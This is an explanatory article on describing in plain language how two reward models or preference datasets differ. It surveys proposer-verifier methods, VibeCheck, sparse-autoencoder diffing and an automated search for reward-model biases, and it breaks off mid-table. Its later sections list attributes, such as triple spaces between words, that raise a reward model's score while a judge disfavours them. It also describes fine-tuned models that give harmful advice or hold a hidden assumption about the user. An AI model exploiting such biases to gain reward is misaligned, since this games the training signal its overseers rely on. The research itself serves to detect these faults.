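# Natural-language descriptions of how two reward models or preference datasets differ

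## What does it mean for two reward models or preference datasets to differ?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use these scores to train language models, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model is itself trained on a preference dataset, a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label recording which one somebody preferred. A developer who replaces one version of a reward model or dataset with another wants to know what will change. Researchers have begun to describe such differences in plain language. They have a language model look through examples and write a sentence such as "the newer reward model scores bulleted lists higher", and then they test the sentence on new examples.

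Two reward models can return very different numbers and still be equivalent in practice. Models with identical benchmark scores can also pick different responses a fifth of the time.

### From a pair of responses to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a preference dataset. A developer gives a prompt to a language model that has already learned from worked examples and samples two responses. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. The two responses form a preference pair, and the annotator's choice is its label. A dataset needs many thousands of these labeled pairs.

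To get a reward model, the developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard construction. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the annotators' choices:

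P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half; if y₁ scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. Training makes the labels as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response) over the dataset. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

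This is a simplification of how people behave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values. A label records which answer won, but not whether the annotator cared about caution or brevity. Training has to fill in the reason, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing reward models.

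The finished reward model then trains a policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's old and new probabilities keeps it near its starting point. A simpler way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so the contents of a dataset matter even to a developer who never builds a reward model.

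### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Take a reward model r and add to it any function f that depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both gain the same amount, and the amount cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same number to the scores of two answers doesn't change the predicted probability that one is preferred, or the training loss. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict that the first answer is preferred with probability 73%, so the second model's higher scores don't mean that it favors the answers more strongly.

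The cancellation carries through to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor disappears once the probabilities have to sum to one. So r and r′ lead to the same policy, and the labels give training no reason to settle on one f over another.

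This causes problems when scores are combined across models or compared across prompts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to pool several reward models, for example by taking the median score, but found the median meaningless when each model could have its own offset for each prompt. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Most published reward models have no such guarantee. Even within a single model, a higher score on one prompt than on another is not evidence of a better response.

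Changing the offset f(x) doesn't affect which response a model scores higher, or by how much. Comparing the size of these gaps across models still requires a common unit, because one model's gaps may be as large as 10 while another's only reach 0.5. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole collection, takes the difference within each pair, and looks for the pairs on which two models' differences are furthest apart. The idea is sound, but the unit is a little awkward because the range of raw scores over many prompts depends on the offsets, so two models with exactly the same gaps could look different. Dividing each model's gaps by the standard deviation of those gaps avoids this problem.

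(A large discrepancy of this sort is also not always a disagreement. If one model puts a response ahead by 0.9 and the other puts the same response ahead by 0.1, they have made the same choice with very different margins.)

### Prompts, responses and labels

Datasets have no scores to compare, but they can differ in more places. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the process that produces a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

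Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and responses)

Change any one of the three and the result is a different dataset.

Two datasets can differ only in their mix of prompts, as when one is a filtered copy of the other. Movva and colleagues, for example, removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, from the datasets they studied before analyzing them. The remaining prompts kept the same responses and labels, but a reward model trained on the filtered copy would see far fewer cases in which correctness determines which response is preferred.

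Movva and colleagues compare the responses in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM samples its responses independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompts one model to write four candidates with diverse values. PRISM's responses to a question about abortion or religion tend to differ in whether they engage with it at all, whereas Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice on mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were sampled, which seems likely, although the annotators and their actual prompts also differed.

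Two preference datasets can differ only in their labels. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, and its voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues made copies of the LMArena data in which they swapped the chosen and rejected responses on up to 1,000 such pairs. The copies contain the same prompts and responses as the original, but a reward model trained on them would learn nearly the opposite preference about refusing. Datasets collected separately rarely differ only in their labels. Annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected for training a helpful and harmless assistant, tended to prefer responses that deflected unethical requests, but they also saw different prompts and responses from those LMArena's voters saw.

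The factorisation yields two terms. A *measurable preference* is an attribute on which the paired responses vary, so that the dataset could reveal a preference about it. An *expressed preference* is an attribute that predicts which response the annotators chose. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels cannot show which the annotators prefer. A developer can identify measurable preferences from the prompts and responses alone, before paying for labels, but needs the labels to identify expressed preferences.

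If one dataset shows a strong preference for humour and another shows none, the second group of annotators may be indifferent to jokes, or they may never have had to choose between a funny response and a serious one. Changing the result would take new annotators if they are indifferent, but new responses if they never had that choice. An expressed preference is also only a correlation, since annotators who pick the funnier response may be picking it for something that tends to come along with humour.

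### What an 80% agreement rate leaves open

If two reward models, A and B, rate the same 1,000 preference pairs and score the same response higher in 800 of them, their agreement rate is 80%. The other 200 pairs are the disagreement set.

The figure is plausible. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had a group of reward models rank a long list of answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, and found a mean Kendall's τ of 0.55 between models. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.55 means agreement on about 78% of pairs. This result comes from one rather odd question, so it should not be taken as typical of reward models in general.

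The same 80% agreement rate could result from very different kinds of disagreement. The 200 pairs on which A and B disagree might each set a bulleted list against plain paragraphs, with B always preferring the list. They might all be requests for something dangerous, where A prefers the refusal and B prefers the answer. Or they might be near-ties across all subjects, decided by small accidents of training. A developer might ignore the first kind of disagreement, would stop a release over the second, and would not need to act on the third.

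Benchmark scores don't show how two reward models differ either. Suppose all 1,000 pairs have human labels. On the 800 agreed pairs, A and B are right or wrong together, so any gap in their accuracy comes from the other 200. If A matches the labels on 100 of those and B matches them on the other 100, the two models tie despite making opposite choices on 200 pairs. If A matches the labels on all 200, it leads by 20 percentage points. Every gap in between is possible at the same agreement rate.

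Reward models trained on the same preference data can have nearly the same accuracy and still favour different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Accuracy on ordinary validation data varied little among the 25. For the largest models on a summarisation task, the mean was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time.

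Public benchmarks have the same weakness on a larger scale. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model scores the correct response highest out of four, and averages the results over six domains such as factuality and safety (one domain, where several answers are correct, has its own scoring rule). Across 113 reward models, this average correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-n. It was much less informative about reinforcement learning, where policies trained with reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 ended up about equally good. One reason for caution, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025), is that a policy in training may produce responses quite unlike those in the benchmark.

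Rankings can even reverse when the test concentrates on pairs that reward models disagree about. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 there. It came last when Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on the pairs where their scores diverged most, agreeing with the judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, on only 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8 on the benchmark, came first with 91.6%. One judge and ten pairs for each match-up are thin evidence for a new ranking, but the result suggests that a model with a high average score can still have systematic problems, which neither ranking describes.

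Researchers have also developed ways to measure the distance between reward functions without labels or a benchmark. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, which removes the parts of each function that cannot affect the best policy, correlates the remaining parts across a chosen set of situations, and converts the correlation into a distance from 0 to 1. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this removal step for evaluating learned rewards on inputs outside their training data. Even a perfect version of EPIC would reduce the 200 disagreements to one number, whatever they were about.

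*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, by Shen, Sharma and Qin, proposes measures of scale, label noise and information content for preference datasets. These measures help in deciding how much data to collect, but they also don't describe what the annotators liked.

### Three designs for an answer in words

One design looks directly at the disagreement set. A proposer, the language model that suggests hypotheses, sees some of the 200 pairs along with each reward model's choice and suggests what B favours more than A does. Researchers then test the suggestion on pairs held back from the search, using significance tests to filter out chance findings. This design requires both models to have scored the same pairs. If two datasets have no pairs in common, a researcher can train a reward model on each and have both models score a shared collection, but this mixes in the chance differences from training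 that Eisenstein and colleagues documented. Few published studies apply this design to a pair of reward models.

Another way is to describe each side separately and compare the descriptions. Movva and colleagues do this when they list each dataset's attributes using only that dataset. This works for any two models or datasets, even if they share no examples. But in the running example, A and B agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs, so an accurate description of either will mostly cover what they share, and the tendency that separates them may be too minor in each to be included. Two descriptions may also use different words for the same attribute, or the same word for different attributes.

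The remaining design measures both sides on a list of attributes fixed in advance. Movva and colleagues also do this, using a dozen attributes. For 10,000 examples from each dataset, a language model marked which response showed each attribute more. The results for both sides are in the same units, so a researcher can subtract one from the other. But if A and B differ on the 200 pairs because of an attribute missing from the list, they may look the same on every attribute measured.

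## How can a language model state the difference between two collections of text?

To find attributes that nobody listed in advance, a method has to start from the data. The methods that do this for preferences grew out of the more general problem of writing a sentence that describes how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) treated that problem as a search for the highest-scoring description, and later systems have followed the same general approach.

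### Propose, then verify

Given two collections of text, D₀ and D₁, Zhong and colleagues look for a short description s, such as "is about sports", that fits the texts in D₁ better than those in D₀. They define h(x₁, x₀) as 1 if people would judge that s fits x₁ better than x₀, and 0 otherwise. The score of a description is its classification accuracy, the average of h over random pairs with x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀. A perfect description scores 1. One that fits both collections equally well scores about one half, because it fits the text from D₁ better in only about half the pairs.

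Nobody can test every English sentence as a description, and scoring even one by this definition means paying people to read hundreds of pairs. Language models do both jobs instead. A proposer reads a few texts and suggests descriptions, and a verifier judges the pairs in place of human readers.

The proposer was GPT-3, whose prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each prompt included five texts from each collection. If the collections overlap, five random texts from D₁ may not show the difference. Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which collection a text came from, and treated the texts it classified most confidently as representative. They drew ten sets of texts from each of three levels (the top 5%, the top 20% and the full collection) and generated two completions per set, which made 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidate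 descriptions.

Without constraints, GPT-3 tended to write completions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and a verifier that reads individual texts cannot check the second because it is about a whole group. The researchers therefore blocked the word "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop, a crude fix that leaves one claim about one text.

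The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Each question went in twice, with the texts in both orders, and the two answers gave an estimate of h:

ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ · (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

Here V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the verifier answers "yes" in both orders, ĥ is ½, which counts as no evidence either way, so a bias towards "yes" cannot inflate the score. Averaging ĥ over 400 random pairs estimates each candidate's classification accuracy, and the system returns the five candidates with the highest estimates.

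Neither the proposer nor the verifier had been built for this work, so Zhong and colleagues made training data for both. They wrote 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, ranging from the use of a particular word to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then generated texts to fit each description, and three crowdworkers checked every text. The proposer learned to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not. The verifier learned to pick which of two texts fit a given description.

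The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had described the positive class in words. The researchers rated each system's five descriptions against the human ones without knowing which system had produced them. For each system, the table counts the datasets by the best rating among its five descriptions.

| System | Same meaning | Close | Only correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
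|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13B) alone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| With the verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| With the verifier and a fine-tuned proposer | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| The same with GPT-3 (175B) | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |

A proposer that could only repeat the 302 training descriptions reached 19%, so memorisation does not explain the gains. The percentages are out of date, since GPT-3 is many generations old, but the division of labour has lasted. One model guesses at differences from a handful of texts, and another checks the guesses on many more.

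The system described one dataset, SUBJ, better than its official description did. Researchers had used SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the objective class as plot summaries of films and the subjective class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that it contains 5,000 review snippets and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. On a dataset of spam messages, the system described the spam as having more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

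The verifier was the weaker of the two components. Even when Zhong and colleagues gave it the correct human description, its classification accuracy stayed well below 1. They also found it detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule would.

### Adding a goal

Two collections usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the user. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a goal in the user's own words, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. A good description must then be both valid and relevant to that goal.

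Validity replaces the earlier score. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h is true of a single text x. Then

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

If every answer is yes or no, V is the share of A in which the description holds minus the share of B in which it holds. Suppose A and B are the chosen responses from two preference datasets, and the description h is "contains a numbered list". If 48% of A's responses and 20% of B's contain one, then V = 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the description holds equally often in both.

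A perfectly valid description can still be useless. If A contains high-scoring student essays and B low-scoring ones, "achieves a higher score" is true of A by construction, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to compare their writing styles. People therefore rate relevance separately from validity, on a scale from 0 to 2. For this teacher's goal, "writes in the first person" gets 2, and "uses the word 'I'" gets 1 because it is only indirect evidence of that style.

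Zhong and colleagues put the goal into the proposer's prompt and collect 60 candidates. The verifier, a Flan-T5 language model they fine-tuned to imitate crowdworkers, estimates the validity of each one. The system drops any candidate whose difference does not reach p < 0.001 on a t-test. It uses half of each collection for these steps and reserves the other half for checking the remaining candidates.

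The accuracy test used 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each, the two collections differed partly in something relevant to the goal, such as topic, and completely in something irrelevant to it, such as language. A system that ignored the goal would tend to report the language. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the full system gave the right answer 27% of the time. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier and 5% without either. An older proposer, text-davinci-003, reached 12% at best. These figures are low, although the test counts only one answer per problem and deliberately makes the wrong answer more conspicuous. The verifier contributed more than the goal, which fits the results from 2022.

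The team also gathered 675 real problems, from airline reviews to political speeches. On a sample of 100, they rated 79% of the candidates fully relevant when the proposer was given the goal and 52% when it was not. The system produced 3,296 findings. Human checks were expensive, so the team picked 21 promising findings by hand, paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to check them, and kept 13 after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

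One finding was that customers of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than the main airline's customers do. The verifier scored this finding's validity at 0.38, while human raters scored it at 0.16. For all five findings the paper describes in detail, the verifier's score was 1.4 to 3 times the human score. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because the system estimates validity on the same half of the data it searched and keeps the hypotheses with high scores. The two sets of scores still had a rank correlation of 0.71 across the findings. A verifier of this kind is therefore more useful for deciding which hypothesis to look at first than for measuring how large a difference is.

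A difference may have several explanations even when people confirm it. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's, with a difference of 0.08. Zhong and colleagues point out that this need not mean family matters more to women. Women might mention other people more often in general, including family members.

### Pairs that share a prompt

One way to compare preference datasets A and B is to pool the chosen responses from each and ask how the pools differ, but this ignores the pairing of chosen and rejected responses. The 0.28 above comes from this calculation, and it seems to show that A's annotators like numbered lists more than B's do.

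In fact, they could like them less. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 pairs. In A, 800 prompts are how-to questions and 200 are about personal problems, and in B the proportions are reversed. The table shows how many responses contain a numbered list.

| | How-to prompts | Personal prompts | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | 460 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 480 |
| A, rejected | 600 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 640 |
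| B, chosen | 140 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 200 |
| B, rejected | 110 of 200 | 30 of 800 | 140 |

A's annotators tended to reject lists on both kinds of prompt, and B's annotators tended to choose them. A's chosen responses contain more lists only because A has more how-to questions, which tend to get lists in both good and bad answers. Comparing the pools of chosen responses mixes the topic of the prompts with the preference of the annotators, and here the effect of topic is large enough to reverse the direction of the difference.

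Comparing each chosen response with the rejected response to the same prompt fixes this. Both answer the same question, so the topic's effect on how common lists are cancels, much as the offset f(x) cancels when two reward scores for one prompt are subtracted. The frequency of lists in chosen responses minus their frequency in rejected ones is 0.48 − 0.64 = −0.16 for A and 0.20 − 0.14 = +0.06 for B, so B's annotators favour lists more than A's do, by 0.22.

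Counting only the pairs in which exactly one response has a list also helps, because it separates the strength of a preference from how often the annotators had the choice. This is the distinction between expressed and measurable preferences again. If both responses have a list in 380 of A's pairs and 80 of B's, that leaves 360 informative pairs in A and 180 in B. The annotators chose the list in 100 of those pairs in A, or 28%, and 120 in B, or 67%.

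The proposer, like the score, has to use both responses to each prompt and the label showing which was chosen. If it reads only the chosen responses from each dataset, it will suggest descriptions such as "gives step-by-step instructions", which is true of A's chosen responses but may reflect A's prompts rather than its annotators' preferences. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs avoids part of this problem, because both score responses to the same prompts.

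### VibeCheck and what makes a good attribute

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applies the proposer and verifier to paired responses, to describe how two language models differ when they answer the same prompts and why people prefer one of them. It calls an attribute a "vibe" and defines it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly. For each prompt, a judge scores the pair 1 if model A's response is further up the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the scale does not apply.

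A good vibe has to meet three criteria, each with its own measurement:

- It is *well-defined* if different judges give the same scores. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. VibeCheck drops anything below 0.2.
- It is *differentiating* if one model's responses consistently sit higher. The measure is the average score over all prompts, and the cut-off is 0.05. If A's response is higher on 45% of prompts and lower on 30%, the average is 0.15.
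- It is *user-aligned* if it helps to predict which response people preferred. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores into a probability, estimates how much each vibe contributes.

Frequent use of the letter "e" could pass the first two tests without explaining why a model is popular. In practice, VibeCheck filters only on those two tests. Dunlap and colleagues assume that vibes are relevant to users because they prompt the proposer for informative ones, and they measure the link with preferences afterwards.

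GPT-4o proposes the vibes, reading 20 prompts per round in batches of five. Two cheaper models then each score every pair of responses on these vibes in both orders, and a score that changes with the order is set to 0. A simple classifier uses the scores to predict which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then reads the pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for a difference missing from the current list. New vibes help little after three to five rounds.

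Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck against an earlier study in which 200 people read answers by humans and by ChatGPT and identified ten differences between them. VibeCheck found eight of the ten, but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts and sticks closely to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that a GPT model has trouble detecting the weaknesses of GPT models. The same problem may arise when the proposer comes from the same family as the reward model under study.

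VibeCheck's main test examined why visitors to Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena, liked Llama-3-70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on standard benchmarks. It described Llama's responses as funnier and friendlier, with more bold type and examples and fewer comments on ethics. Voters tended to favour these traits, though the paper's summary makes no separate claim about friendliness. Using the traits it found, VibeCheck identified which model wrote a response 80% of the time and predicted the voters' choice 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

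Ten stock attributes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any data were worse at identifying the model (72%) but predicted the voters' choices equally well (61%). This fits the loop's design, since it searches for attributes that separate the models, and an attribute can do that without affecting which response people prefer. To describe a preference dataset, the loop should instead use a classifier that predicts the label, and to compare two reward models, it should use one that predicts which of them preferred the response.

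On news summaries, an AI judge preferred Cohere's Command X to a rival model 71% of the time, and VibeCheck's attributes predicted the judge's choice with 61% accuracy. On mathematics problems, the win rate was 76% and the accuracy was 73%. In both comparisons, always guessing the model that won more often would have been more accurate, unless the test pairs were split more evenly than these win rates suggest. The attributes may be real differences between the models, but these figures do not show that they explain the judge's choices.

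### When a preference depends on the topic

Comparing responses within pairs controls for differences in topic between the responses, but annotators' preferences can still depend on the topic. Dunlap and colleagues found that humour, formality and emotional expression were associated with winning on writing prompts and with losing on science and coding prompts. So two groups of annotators with identical tastes can look different if one sees more coding questions. Suppose both groups choose the list in 70% of informative how-to pairs and 30% of informative personal ones. With an 80:20 mix of how-to and personal pairs, the overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. With a 20:80 mix it is 38%, and the 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts.

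Social scientists know this problem well. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes an analysis of American political speech in which mentions of national parks appeared to indicate a speaker's party. The uneven spread of public land across the states was enough to produce this pattern. The paper proposes comparing texts within groups that the researcher defines, such as topics.

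Their system begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, where each number tends to track one recognisable concept. A regression then picks the concepts that best separate the two collections, and a language model puts them into words. Xu and colleagues alter the regression. For each concept they subtract its average within the topic, do the same for the variable that marks which collection a text belongs to, and give texts on rare topics more weight. Only differences inside a topic are left. (Comparing a chosen response with its rejected partner is the same operation, with every prompt as a topic of its own.)

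The test used summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that the differences to be found were in topics that were rare in one collection. Each output was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the true differences. In the hardest setting, the altered regression scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.39. A language model that proposed hypotheses directly from sample texts scored 0.07, and a variant that took the topics into account did no better.

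The subtraction works only if a difference has the same direction in every topic. If annotators like humour in stories and dislike it in code, the two effects can cancel out. Xu and colleagues handle such cases by letting each concept have a separate effect in each group. In their tests, only this method recovered differences that changed direction. It is less reliable when a topic is rare, because few texts on the topic contain any given concept.

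### Do sparse autoencoders find better differences?

The direct proposer did poorly on the congressional bills, so asking a language model to read examples may not be the right way to search for differences. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for an alternative in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pass every text through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 65,000 concepts appear in it. They then subtract each concept's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other, which in effect gives every concept a validity score at once. A language model relabels the 200 concepts with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses, which a judge checks against every response.

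On responses from real models, the hypotheses found this way had larger verified differences on average than those from two proposer pipelines modelled on VibeCheck, and they were cheaper to find. One was that Grok-4 asks for additional context more often than nine other leading models, with a lead of 46 percentage points over the nearest.

The autoencoder method has a much smaller advantage when only two things are compared. For a comparison of one model with nine others, it used 3.5 million tokens and the proposers used 25 million or more, because the autoencoder method can reuse its concept records for each comparison. For a pair of models, it used 0.7 million tokens and the proposers used 1.3 and 1.7 million. Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of responses in which at least one hypothesis held for the target model alone. The autoencoder had the highest coverage in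 the many-model comparisons and equal or slightly lower coverage in the two-model ones. On film descriptions with known genres, asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 for similarity to the known difference, while the autoencoder scored 0.75. The two scored nearly the same when the known difference was one of tone.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, directly compared an improved proposer pipeline with the autoencoder. In the pipeline, a language model lists the differences between the two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a clustering step groups similar differences, and each cluster becomes one hypothesis. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses applied about equally often and identified the right model about equally often, but they were worded differently. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite,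 the proposer's hypothesis was that the newer one uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Kempf and colleagues also object to ranking hypotheses by a difference in frequency, as the validity score does. They separate it into two numbers. *Frequency*, f, is the share of pairs in which the judge finds that the hypothesis applies more to one response than to the other. *Accuracy*, a, is the share of those pairs in which it applies to the predicted side. On paired data the difference score equals

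f × (2a − 1)

A hypothesis scores 0.10 if it applies to 10% of pairs and is always right on them, or if it applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a difference is rare but consistent or widespread but slight.

They compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the copy gave harmful advice, a hypothesis with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%. Its difference score is only 0.034, so a change in formatting could rank above it, even though a developer comparing two reward models would want to see the harmful advice first.

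In another experiment, a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found this difference. Both instead reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the model never stated it in its responses. Prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about the user might have helped, but a better proposer would not have.

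## How can hypotheses be drawn from the cases where two reward models disagree?

The systems described so far compare collections of text, or the language models that wrote them. A reward model doesn't generate text, so a proposer has to work from the scores it gives to other models' responses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for attributes that raise a reward model's score but make a judge (a language model asked which of two responses is better) less likely to choose the response. They wanted to find faults in a single reward model, and used the judge as a stand-in for good taste. But they say the same setup works for any two models, reward models or judges, even if neither is better than the other.

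### Two measurements of one attribute

Suppose the attribute A is "ends with the exact phrase 'Hope this helps!'". A third language model, the rewriter, adds the phrase to a response and changes as little else as possible. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Write y₁ for the version with the attribute and y₀ for the version without it. Wang and colleagues make many such pairs and compute two numbers:

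R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers y₁

R(A) is in the reward model's own units, and any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels out. J(A) is a win rate from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the judge has no overall preference. The attribute is a *bias* if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9 on average, but J(A) was 0.50, so the phrase isn't a bias in this sense.

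A simpler method would take natural responses to the same prompt and subtract the average score of those without the attribute from the average score of those with it. Wang and colleagues decided against this because a rare attribute might hardly ever appear in the samples. With a rewriter, they can measure an attribute even if no sampled response has it.

They only edit responses to add an attribute. Most of the attributes they tested were rare in the original responses, so they used each original as y₀ instead of paying for a second edit to remove the attribute. But a few attributes were already present in up to a third of the originals. Both responses in those pairs have the attribute, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

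### The search step by step

Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 table, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as debugging Python code or asking for agreement with a conspiracy theory, and generated synthetic user prompts for each. They then generated responses with six open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters.

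The proposer reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by the reward model's score, and suggests attributes that are more common among the high-scoring responses. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores before showing them, so the responses the reward model scored highest appeared to be the worst, which encouraged the proposer to suggest undesirable attributes. They also didn't tell the proposer that the scores came from a reward model under investigation, because it might then have listed well-known biases from its training data. A language model groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group, which leaves about 64 candidates per topic.

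Five rounds of testing and revision follow. Each round works like this:

1. The rewriter adds each candidate attribute to responses from a fresh batch of 16 or 32 prompts, and the reward model scores the pairs. Up to 40% of the candidates, those with the lowest R(A), drop out.
2. The judge compares the pairs for the candidates that remain. Up to 30%, those with the highest J(A), drop out.
3. The search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, or 10 in the last round.
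4. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, with the survivor's history of earlier versions and scores in its prompt. Survivors and variations enter the next round together.

A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both measurements and better on one. Suppose three candidates have (R(A), J(A)) values of (2.0, 0.4), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). The first two are on the frontier because the first has the larger effect on the reward and the judge favors the second less. The third is not, because it is worse than the second on both measurements. When the frontier has fewer than 16 candidates, the search keeps them and adds more from the frontier of the remaining candidates.

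The process tests 320 attributes per topic, counting the original 64 and 64 variations in each of four rounds. The researchers then test the ten finalists on new prompts, using three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) instead of one. A finalist passes if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, both by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of tests. Typically, zero to five pass per topic. Finally, the researchers read the list, merge duplicates and remove anything people would not consider a fault.

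### What the search found

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge on a test set that no earlier step had used. To count as significant for either model, an effect had to hold with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows six of the 17, with results for GPT-5 mini, Haiku and Grok in that order.

| Attribute | R(A) | J(A) | Significant for |
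|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
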